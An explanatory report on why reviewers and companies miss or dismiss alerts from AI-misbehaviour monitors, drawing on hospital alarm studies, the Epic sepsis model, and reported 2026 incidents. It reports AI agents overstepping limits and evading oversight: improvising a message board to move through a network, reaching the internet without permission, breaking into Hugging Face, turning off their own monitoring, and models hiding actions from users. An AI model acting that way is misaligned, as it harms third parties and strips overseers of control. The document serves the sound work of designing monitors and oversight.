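Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

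That decline looks like fatigue, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If the testers had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. Most testers missed the dangerous command even when it came early. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts. They may also have judged that little could go wrong, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own code.

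Even the decline has more than one explanation. After fifty harmless prompts in a row, a tester has reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, so a tester who was discounting the prompts would also have become less careful. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could account for part of the difference. Anthropic had an interest in showing that human review was weak, because it used the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment still improves on the video studies of nurses in one way, because the experimenters knew the right answer to every test prompt.

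Real users were more selective than the 97% suggests. When Claude presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time. People can reject a plan because they dislike the design, so this doesn't measure attention to danger, but it does suggest that users were still reading some of what the agent showed them. Many also avoided prompts through their settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks. A developer checking whether users have given up on its alarms should examine their settings as well as their responses.

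To separate fatigue from discounting, a developer can plant test flags with known answers and vary both when they appear in a reviewer's shift and which monitor they seem to come from. Tired reviewers will miss more flags late in the shift, regardless of the monitor, and will improve after a rest, so they need fewer flags each or shorter sessions. Reviewers who are discounting will judge flags well from a monitor that has usually been right and badly from one that has usually been wrong, at any hour. They need a more precise monitor, or enough information with each flag to check it quickly.

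### Commercial pressure

People under commercial pressure may notice that a trigger has fired, believe it and still decide not to carry out the planned response. A sign of this is that similar evidence leads to different decisions depending on how much the response would hurt the business. For example, managers might overturn reviewers' findings more often in the two weeks before a release. Those weeks are also busy, so a fair comparison would be with equally busy weeks with no release approaching.

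The obvious remedy is to let someone who does not gain from dismissing the trigger decide how to respond to it. A developer can also make the first required step less disruptive. For example, a manager who would resist taking a model out of service for a month might readily withdraw its permission to change training data for a day while someone investigates.

Public evidence of such pressure is limited and disputed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki that spring and that the company had known for weeks. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen its investigation, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) adds that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet, and that OpenAI denied that any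 of its lawyers had pressured them. These accounts concern investigation and disclosure, and they don't establish that anyone kept a model running because stopping it would have been expensive.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the seals in these joints after earlier flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and NASA and its contractor had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly believed they were following the rules, so normalization can occur without anyone knowingly sacrificing safety to meet a schedule.

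A possible example comes from the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, 2026. Staff investigated and found that agents taking a cybersecurity test had improvised a message board and were using it to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier, and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

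Fatigue is a poor explanation for the June decision, because the staff answered the alert and traced its cause. They didn't dismiss it as a false alarm either. They may have been so used to agents looking for ways around a test that one more example did not seem serious, or they may simply have misjudged the danger. Nothing OpenAI has published about their reasoning shows which explanation is right.

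When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the OpenAI leaders handling it did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed a few days later. A reviewer should therefore check whether an alert reached anyone with the authority to act before asking why that person ignored it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while Axios quotes the technical report as saying "could have".

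A stronger sign of normalization is that people cite earlier incidents as a reason to do less about a new one. OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the takeover because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Similarity may justify a shorter public report, but it is a poor reason for less concern, since a second case makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

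The October cases are harder to classify. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately. OpenAI had also seen several earlier cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off. It may have grown used to such behavior, or it may have correctly judged the immediate harm to be small. Its later actions are some evidence against complacency. It updated an automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans further tests of why the agents did it instead of accepting the "benign" explanation and closing the cases.

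If a company has normalized a behavior, its records should show the same behavior getting lower severity grades over time. An outside reviewer can check by taking 20 old cases and 20 recent ones, removing the dates, and asking people who don't work there to grade them all. If they grade both sets alike but the company graded the recent ones lower, its standard has probably slipped. The company may instead have learned that the behavior is harmless, but then it should be able to produce the investigation that showed this.

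The remedy is to write down the standard, with example cases and the grade each one deserves. The company should also forbid staff from closing a case only because it resembles an earlier one. Until someone has found the cause, a repeat should get at least the same grade as the original.

### What better precision can and cannot fix

The monitor raises 1,000 flags a month, and ten of them are real. If its engineers removed 500 harmless flags without losing any real ones, tired reviewers would have half as much to read. Reviewers who had been discounting the flags would also have more reason to trust each one, because one in 50 would be real instead of one in 100, though that may still be too few.

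A company under commercial pressure may ignore a trigger even when responding would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Suppose, with invented figures, that responding to a firing costs the company $20 million, and that ignoring a real problem would do $4 billion of harm. Counting everyone's losses, responding is worthwhile if the chance that the firing is real exceeds 0.5% ($20 million divided by $4 billion). But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, or $400 million, responding is worthwhile for the company only if that chance exceeds 5%.

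If 2% of firings are real, such a company will ignore a trigger that everyone else would want it to obey. It would respond if the share rose to 10%, so better precision can help when the company bears enough of the harm. But if it expects to bear only $10 million, responding costs it more than ignoring the problem, even when the firing is certainly real. Only a cheaper response, a larger penalty or a different decision-maker would help then.

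Improving precision helps even less with normalization, because nobody disputes that the behavior occurred. It could even make normalization worse. Suppose reviewers correctly find that a model hid an action from its user, but mark the case "known behavior, no action needed". Someone who later measures precision by counting the flags that led to action will conclude that the monitor is imprecise, and engineers may then adjust it to stop flagging concealment.

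### Whether fatigue is the wrong worry

There is a good argument that fatigue is the wrong thing to focus on. A commitment trigger might fire three times a year, too rarely to wear anyone out. But the executives who have to respond have a strong motive to explain it away each time, and they usually can, because nobody understands AI models well enough to be sure what a warning sign means.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with the Titan submersible. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fiber hull with sensors and told critics they would warn of trouble. In 2018 the company fired its director of marine operations, who had argued that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors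 recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate then made a few more deep dives without incident. In June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

In this account, OceanGate's staff had a reading that was probably correct but did not recognize it as an emergency. Hundreds of false alarms had not led them to stop listening, so fewer false alarms would have made no difference.

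According to the same page, AI companies have not meaningfully reacted to the warning signs they have already received. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is partial evidence against this. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In an interview quoted on the blog thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure in limited internal use, then restored limited access after adding monitoring and other safeguards.

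The training pause, though, came after a break-in at another company had already become public. Suspending a model that only some employees used probably caused little disruption. We can't tell from either case what a developer would do about a warning sign that only it could see, if acting on it meant holding back a major release.

This objection is persuasive about executives, but it leaves out the people who review flags. A trigger that counts confirmed cases depends on these reviewers, who can face far more than three decisions a year. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. The published figure for OpenAI's internal reviewers is much lower, so their load is not yet heavy. It will become heavy if companies expand monitoring faster than they add reviewers or improve the monitors.

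Repeated harmless firings also give an excuse to an executive who wants to ignore a trigger. OceanGate's uneventful dives after the bang must have made the strain reading look less alarming. An executive can dismiss a trigger's 41st firing by pointing to the 40 that came to nothing, and may sincerely believe that argument, but would need a better one to dismiss the first firing in two years. Reducing needless firings therefore helps somewhat even when the underlying problem is commercial pressure, though it doesn't remove the motive to ignore the trigger.

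### A worked diagnosis

A developer can use its own records to weigh several possible causes together, as Bonafide's team did in its larger video study. No published study has tested the following procedure on AI reviewers.

Suppose the invented concealment trigger, which fires when reviewers confirm three cases in 30 days, has not fired for six months. Monitors still raise 2,000 flags a month, but reviewers now confirm one case a month, down from four. The company believes the reviewers are tired and plans to halve the number of flags.

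An outside reviewer first plants 80 test flags, all showing real concealment. Half appear early in a shift and half late, and each half is split evenly between a monitor with a good record and one with a bad record. The company's reviewers recognize the concealment in 34 of the 40 early flags and 31 of the 40 late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They recognize it in 33 of the 40 flags from the good monitor and 32 of the 40 from the bad one. Neither fatigue nor discounting can explain much of the fall.

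The outsider then reads the dispositions, the written records of what reviewers concluded and did. In six months, reviewers agreed 30 times that a model had hidden an action from its user. They confirmed six of these cases and closed the other 24 as "known behavior". The closures are spread evenly, with no cluster before the company's two releases, so commercial pressure is not the most likely cause either. It is more likely that the reviewers have come to accept concealment as normal.

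At five cases a month, the trigger should have fired in most months. Halving the number of flags would not have helped, because the reviewers had already found the 30 cases. The company should reopen the 24 it closed and stop accepting "known behavior" as a reason to close future cases.

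## Counting firings and sorting them by what they required

Before a developer changes a trigger, it should count how often the trigger fires and work out what the firings required. The UCSF alarm study is a good model for such an audit because the researchers counted every alarm, judged a large set of them by hand and measured how closely the judges agreed.

### What the San Francisco researchers counted

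Throughout March 2013, Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from 77 beds in five adult intensive care units, along with the patients' heart tracings, pressures and alarm settings. The university's ethics committee waived individual consent because the monitoring was part of ordinary care. The study therefore covers all 461 patients in those units that month, not only those willing to take part.

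The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 1.15 million were for the heart's rhythm, 610,000 for a vital sign outside its limits, and 790,000 for a technical problem. Most appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560, or 15%, made a sound, which works out to 187 per bed per day.

The figure of 187 is per occupied bed, and patients occupied an average of 65.9 of the 77 beds each day. Dividing by all 77 gives 160. Either is defensible, but a hospital that switched from occupied beds to all beds could report a 14% drop in alarm burden with the same number of alarms. An AI developer can similarly count flags per session, per user or per reviewer, so it should pick one before the audit and keep it.

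### How they judged whether an alarm was true

Because 2.5 million alarms were too many to check by hand, the researchers chose six kinds of audible rhythm alarm, which had gone off 12,671 times in 250 patients. Four nurses with doctorates judged these alarms after taking a ten-week course in reading ECGs and a three-hour course in the study's written rules. For each alarm, they saw ten seconds of all seven ECG views and a second page with the other waveforms, such as blood pressure. They could scroll backward and forward if they needed to see more. They failed to reach a verdict on only 15 alarms.

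| Alarm | Number | Patients | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 792 | 113 | 260 | 531 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective pumping) | 158 | 19 | 107 | 51 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 183 | 502 | 3,352 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (lower chambers set a pace of 50–100) | 4,361 | 99 | 224 | 4,135 | 94.8% |
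| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 140 | 272 | 1,963 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (lower chambers set a pace of 50 or less) | 1,260 | 39 | 40 | 1,219 | 96.7% |
| All six | 12,671 | 250 | 1,405 | 11,251 | 88.8% |

Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false, but two in three ventricular fibrillation alarms were true, so a nurse who applied the average to every alarm would be badly wrong about those. A single accuracy figure for an AI company's monitors could mislead reviewers in the same way.

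The audit also found that only about 9% of false alarms had a poor signal, which ruled out the obvious explanation that noisy signals caused most of them. Without the audit, a hospital could have spent a year improving its electrodes and still had most of its false alarms.

To test the nurses' consistency, the researchers had pairs of them judge 300 alarms separately. The pairs agreed on 95%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

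kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most cases have the same answer. Two people who each labeled a random 89% of alarms false would still agree on about 80% of all the alarms.

The published numbers don't quite fit that mix. Agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.86 together imply chance agreement of about 64%, so the 300 alarms probably included a larger share of true ones than the full set did. With the full set's mix, 95% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75, which is still respectable. Because kappa depends on the mix, it is worth publishing the judges' full table of answers along with it.

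The study has no count of events that should have set off an alarm and didn't. All 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month came with multiple alarms, which made the researchers confident that the monitors had missed no lethal events. They could not be as confident about less serious events.

### Correct alarms that called for no treatment

Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Drew and colleagues excluded that patient and timed the remaining 168 episodes. Of these, 25 lasted ten seconds or more, and 12 reached 30 seconds, the treatment guideline's threshold for drugs. Those 12 made up about one in 320 of all 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms.

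Those 12 were all life-threatening emergencies, in six patients, one of whom survived to leave the hospital. A rule that identifies which alarms needed treatment can therefore be terrible for deciding when to sound one. The researchers thought making a monitor wait 30 seconds would be too extreme.

All 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm were nonactionable, including the 224 that were correct, because the guideline recommends no treatment for that rhythm. Brief changes that need no response were also common among ST-segment alarms. The ST segment is the part of the ECG that can reveal a poor blood supply to the heart.

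What counts as actionable can also change. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors thought that premature beats led to lethal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them. In 1989 a large trial found that patients who took drugs to suppress these beats died more often than those who took a placebo. Nearly 25 years later, the UCSF monitors still produced 854,901 alarms for premature beats in a month, a third of the total, though the hospital had silenced them. Researchers know far less about which precursor behaviors in AI models lead to serious misbehavior, so an auditor should record the reason for each judgment and expect to revisit some of them.

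### When one patient produces half the alarms

One patient set off 5,725 (45%) of the 12,671 alarms that the nurses judged. This patient's heartbeat produced only a weak signal in most ECG views, and the monitor kept missing beats.

The rate of false alarms was high among the other patients too. Even if all 5,725 of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were also false. The number of false alarms, however, depended heavily on which patients were in the unit that month.

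Another patient had persistent atrial fibrillation and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, just over the alarm limit of 130. The monitor produced 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the rate, and nobody adjusted the settings. If all of these sounded, as they would have under the hospital's default settings, this patient accounted for about 8% of the month's audible alarms in five units.

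An audit should therefore report how many separate sources the firings came from and how many came from the largest one. In an AI company, the counterpart of such a patient might be a badly built test, a team with unusual habits, or a long-running agent that repeats the same action all night. Flags that all come from one broken test provide much less evidence than the same number from separate sources.

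### Labeling alarms by the million

A large hospital produces too many alarms for people to judge by hand. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a computer to judge them at the Charité hospital in Berlin, whose intensive care data included 13.5 million alarms from 7,163 patients. The paper cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable.

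Their method consists of eight general rules. After an alarm for oxygen, blood pressure or heart rate, the computer searches the patient's record for an intervention within a set time, such as stronger breathing support or a changed drug dose. If it finds one that fits the alarm, it labels the alarm actionable. Examining the patient, changing the alarm limits and putting a sensor back in place do not count. The team also left out interventions that staff tended to record late or only in free text.

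The label depends on what the staff did, which is not always what the patient needed. If an overworked nurse ignores an alarm that mattered, the computer finds no intervention and labels the alarm nonactionable. A ward with severe alarm fatigue would then seem to have mostly needless alarms, and the hospital might remove the ones its nurses should have answered. The computer can also label a needless alarm actionable if a dose change that a doctor had already planned happens to follow it.

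Counting ignored flags as harmless would be the same mistake. Automatic labels are still useful for finding patterns in a large set if people also label a random sample by examining the evidence and compare the results.

### Running a trigger silently on past records

The hospital method suggests a procedure for AI triggers. Developers already do parts of it, but the procedure as a whole is an inference. The first step is to apply the proposed trigger to several months of stored records, with no notifications or consequences when it fires. Before committing to act on the trigger, the developer learns how often it would have fired, and no release depends on how people judge the results.

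The records have to include ordinary days, because alarm burden depends on how often a trigger fires in a quiet week. Replaying known incidents can't measure that, though it can show whether the trigger would have caught them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic separately from tests of the company's monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

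Records can also contain misconduct that no monitor flagged. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehavior in real conversations from users' responses to it. An auditor could run such a search alongside the trigger and check whether both find the same cases.

Old records come from older models, which may misbehave in different ways. Engineers may also have built the monitor with those incidents in mind, in which case it would do better on them than on new ones. Running the monitor silently on live traffic for a month, just before the trigger takes effect, would help with both problems.

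Someone also has to keep the records. At the Charité, the monitoring system held its alarm logs for only 90 days, so staff regularly copied them to a USB stick, and only one unit ended up with complete logs for the whole period. Outside companies that build on OpenAI's models face a similar problem. OpenAI warns them that its misalignment alerts are not a complete audit history. An alert can arrive without a reason. The monitoring also doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces, so a customer who counted only the alerts could mistake missing coverage for good behavior.

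Before sampling, the auditor merges flags that concern the same action, since one hidden file change might set off three monitors. The auditor then groups the remaining flags by source and draws a random sample from each group, so that one noisy test doesn't fill the whole sample. If the monitor assigns severity grades, reviewers should read every flag in the highest grade.

### Four labels for a firing

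Two reviewers then label each sampled firing without seeing each other's answers or the original disposition. They need more labels than "true" and "false", for the same reason as at UCSF. The examples in this table are invented and use the concealment trigger, which withdraws a model's permissions after three confirmed cases in 30 days.

| Label | Example from an AI company | Hospital counterpart |
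|---|---|---|
| Artifact of the test | A tester told the model to hide a file change, to see whether the monitor would notice | Toothbrushing that looks like a dangerous rhythm |
| Real but harmless | The model deleted its own temporary file and left this out of its summary | A fast rhythm that stops by itself after four seconds |
| Real and needing a fix | The model overwrote an engineer's work and reported only that the code now ran | Low oxygen that persists until a nurse adjusts the supply |
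| Real and meeting the commitment | The model changed a file its user had put off limits, then denied having touched it | A cardiac arrest, which brings the resuscitation team |

The first label also covers a monitor's mistakes, such as overlooking a message in which the model reported what it had done. The third label differs from the second in that someone has to change something as a result. The failures that led OpenAI to pause internal access to a model in July 2026 fit the third, since the company had to build new evaluations to catch them.

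Public examples of the fourth are harder to find. OpenAI's two-week pause in training, which thezvi discussed, was a large enough response, but the company seems to have decided on it at the time, and the fourth requires a commitment written down beforehand.

Sorting can also expose loose wording. Read literally, the concealment trigger covers any action that a model hides from its user, so a model would lose its permissions over three unreported temporary files in a month. Reviewers should label each case by whether the commitment was meant to catch it, then check whether the literal wording gives the same result. If the results often differ, the developer should rewrite the trigger before adopting it.

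Reviewers will be unable to classify some firings. The UCSF nurses were undecided about roughly one alarm in 850, but they could consult a blood pressure tracing or six other views of the same heartbeat. Nobody has an equivalent for a model's motives, and OpenAI itself could not explain why its agents had weakened their own monitoring in October. Reviewers should be allowed to answer "undetermined", and the audit should report how often they did. If they have to choose one of the four labels every time, they will probably label the firings they are unsure about "harmless".

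### Measuring agreement between reviewers

When nearly every firing is harmless, percent agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 firings and decide only whether each one is real. They agree that 92 are not real and that two are, and they split on the other six, with each reviewer calling three of them real. Their agreement is 94%, but because each calls five firings real, chance alone would produce agreement of about 90.5%, and their kappa is only about 0.37. They agree on only two of the eight firings that at least one of them calls real.

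A result like that means the written rules are not yet good enough, or the records don't contain enough evidence to apply them. A third person can settle the disputed cases, as the lead researcher did at UCSF, but the reviewers should also add those cases to the rules as examples and then test themselves on new cases.

Some disagreements between reviewers over the four labels matter more than others. If they disagree about whether a firing was an artifact or harmless, no model loses its permissions either way. But the choice between "needing a fix" and "meeting the commitment" determines whether the company has to act, so a developer should report disagreements over it separately, even if there are only a few.

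### A worked audit

Suppose a developer runs the concealment trigger's monitors on six months of records and gets 12,000 flags. Merging repeated flags leaves 8,000 separate events. Of these, 3,000 came from one coding test whose log was missing the model's messages to the user, so everything the model did looked hidden. When engineers restore the messages and rerun the monitors, the flags on those 3,000 events disappear.

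The monitors have graded 200 of the remaining 5,000 events as severe, and reviewers read all of them. They label 176 as artifacts, 10 as real but harmless, 12 as needing a fix, and 2 as meeting the commitment. They also read a random sample of 300 from the other 4,800 events and find no real concealment.

The reviewers have the dates of the 24 real cases, so the developer can count how often the trigger would have fired under different wordings.

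| Cases that count toward the limit | Cases in six months | Limit | Firings in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every real concealment | 24 | Three in 30 days | 5 |
| Those needing a fix or worse | 14 | Three in 30 days | 2 |
| Only those meeting the commitment | 2 | Three in 30 days | 0 |
| Only those meeting the commitment | 2 | One | 2 |

The first version would have taken the model out of service nearly every month, partly because of temporary files. The third would have done nothing about a model that twice broke an explicit rule and lied about it. A limit of one makes more sense for conduct that serious, and executives could examine each firing properly if there were only two in six months.

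Reviewers found nothing in a random sample of 300 events, but the full 4,800 could still contain some of the cases they were looking for. When a random sample of *n* cases contains none of the kind sought, their true share is at most roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 1%, or 48 of the 4,800 events, twice as many as the reviewers found among the severe ones. Reading 600 events and finding nothing would lower the limit to 24. The developer should publish the upper limit with its results, because the counts in the table could be well below the true numbers.

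### What developers publish about their own flags

Outsiders would need the underlying records to repeat such an audit, and they mostly have totals and selected cases. One of the few published counts comes from AiNews, which reports that roughly 1,000 conversations reached OpenAI's reviewers over five months. UCSF had that many audible alarms about every two hours. A trigger that fired on each of those conversations would have gone off several times a day, and one that required OpenAI's highest severity grade would never have gone off.

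A count of flags means little unless readers know at what stage the flags were counted. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in October has four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. A suspicious action could set off a probe and never reach a person. By early 2026, Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged staged attacks, but not how often those attacks got through the later filters to a human reviewer.

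The other public source is the set of incidents OpenAI has chosen to disclose. The six reports it released with its reporting framework in September 2026 covered behavior from the previous six months. According to Fortune, it had published 19 cases in all by October 16, most of them from May or June. If "most" means at least ten, at least four fell within a single 30-day period. A trigger set at three cases of any kind in 30 days would have fired at least once by the end of June, but someone relying on the framework's reports would not have known until the autumn.

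The total of 19 doesn't separate concealment from other misconduct, so it can't be used to work out how often the narrower concealment trigger would have fired. It also combines incidents of very different sizes. The agents that took over the German wiki made more than 15,000 edits, which could reasonably count as one incident or as thousands. The concentration in May and June might mean that the models behaved worse then, that people used them more, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face break-in.

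These figures also do not show what share of flags were real, because the 1,000 conversations include deliberate tests and the 19 cases are not a count of the flags reviewers confirmed. For each monitor, a developer would have to publish the number of sessions it covered, the number of flags that reached a person, how many of those came from deliberate tests, and how many of the rest received each label.

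## Calculating how likely a firing is to be real

Before anyone reads a monitor's flags, a developer can estimate what share of them will be real, known as the positive predictive value. The developer calculates it from the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches), its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags) and the base rate (how common real cases are).

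### Why a rare problem produces mostly false flags

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company monitors a million sessions in a month and that a model seriously misbehaves in ten of them. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 999,990 sessions. Reviewers would receive about 1,009 flags, and fewer than 1% of them would be real.

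The general formula is:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The formula divides the share of sessions that the monitor correctly flags by the share that it flags, correctly or not.

More than 99 in 100 flags here are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.1%. Mistaking that rate for the share of flags that are wrong is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) borrows an example from the security researcher Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it has a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the test catches everyone who is ill, about 99 of every 100 people who test positive are healthy. The paper's detector for malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than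 its developers expected, and they later attributed this to the base-rate fallacy.

When real cases are this rare, lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than raising sensitivity. Raising the hypothetical monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting its false-positive rate to a tenth would increase it to about 8%. For half of its flags to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about nine harmless sessions in a million.

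The predictive value also falls when the model improves. If better training reduced the real cases from ten a month to one, the same monitor would still raise about 1,000 false flags a month. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be real, so reviewers would have more reason to distrust the monitor.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many American hospitals learned about predictive value from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and a high score could set off an alert.

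In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, a base rate of 6.6%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, and its false-positive rate was about 17%. With these rates, the formula gives a predictive value of 12%.

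Even fewer of the alerts could have changed a patient's treatment. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. The other sepsis patients the model flagged were already getting prompt treatment, so their alerts were correct but probably added little.

The dispute over these results was partly about what counts as a real case. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He objected to a definition based on billing codes alone. The first version also did poorly in two Houston emergency departments, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes and, within a six-hour window, a sensitivity of 14.7%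 and a predictive value of 7.6%.

Epic has since replaced the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the second version came out in November 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set each site's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

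| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | False-positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

At the same sensitivity, the old model's predictive value ranged from 7% to 14%, so the new one is clearly better. The table also shows why one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's. MetroHealth's base rate was less than half of Michigan's, but its predictive value was higher because its false-positive rate was much lower. With Michigan's false-positive rate, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been real.

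These figures count each patient's stay once, but staff may get many alerts about the same patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training in three Boston-area hospitals. The predictive value was 14.5% (about six false alerts for every true one) when they counted hospital stays and about 4% (about 24 false alerts for every true one) when they counted individual predictions. An AI developer would see a similar gap if it calculated predictive value per session but its reviewers received a separate flag for each suspicious action.

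An Epic spokesperson quoted by the health journalist Vaidya pointed out that much of the published criticism concerns the old model. But more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using that model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new version, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues.

### Published figures for AI monitors

Researchers have measured some of the same quantities for AI monitors, usually where misconduct is much more common than ten cases in a million. AEI, an American think tank, reported figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's behavior and risks. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning had a predictive value of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. Deceptive reasoning appeared in about 2.1% of responses. If it was equally common in the cases used to test the monitor, the monitor's false-positive rate was about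 0.4%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before another model takes them. To correct for the base-rate fallacy, it calculates predictive value as if 8% of cases were unethical. It classifies a monitor as informative if the monitor misses no more than 25% of real cases and has a predictive value of at least 70%. A monitor could meet that standard with a false-positive rate of 2.8%.

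*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measured how well monitors detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A guard model, trained to spot bad behavior, caught 33.7% of cases at a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 44.1% at 2%. Adding a detector for statistically unusual text raised detection at the 2% false-positive rate to 56.3%. The guard model was built on Gemma 2 9B, a small model by current standards, so leading developers' monitors may well do better.

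The next table applies these rates to the invented million sessions with ten real cases.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 reasoning monitor | 84% | about 0.4% | 8.4 | 4,200 | 0.2% |
| Guard model, strict setting | 33.7% | 0.5% | 3.4 | 5,000 | 0.07% |
| Guard model, loose setting | 44.1% | 2% | 4.4 | 20,000 | 0.02% |
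| Minimum standard in *PreAct-Bench* | 75% | 2.8% | 7.5 | 28,000 | 0.03% |

The GPT-5 monitor's predictive value drops from 81% to 0.2% only because the cases are rarer. The comparison is rough because it treats a response like a session and mild deception like serious misconduct. But anyone who quotes a monitor's predictive value should also give the base rate at which it holds.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports more encouraging results. OpenAI ran its monitor ten times on each of 21 real internal transcripts that staff had labeled severity 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, and the monitor graded them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time.

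OpenAI also reran parts of internal coding sessions and had the monitor grade the model's final turn in each. The monitor gave grade 3 to 0.01% of these turns and never gave grade 4. Even if all of those grade 3s were wrong, the false-positive rate at that grade was about 0.01%. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 100 false flags. If those sessions also included ten serious cases and the monitor caught nearly all of them, about one flag in ten would be real.

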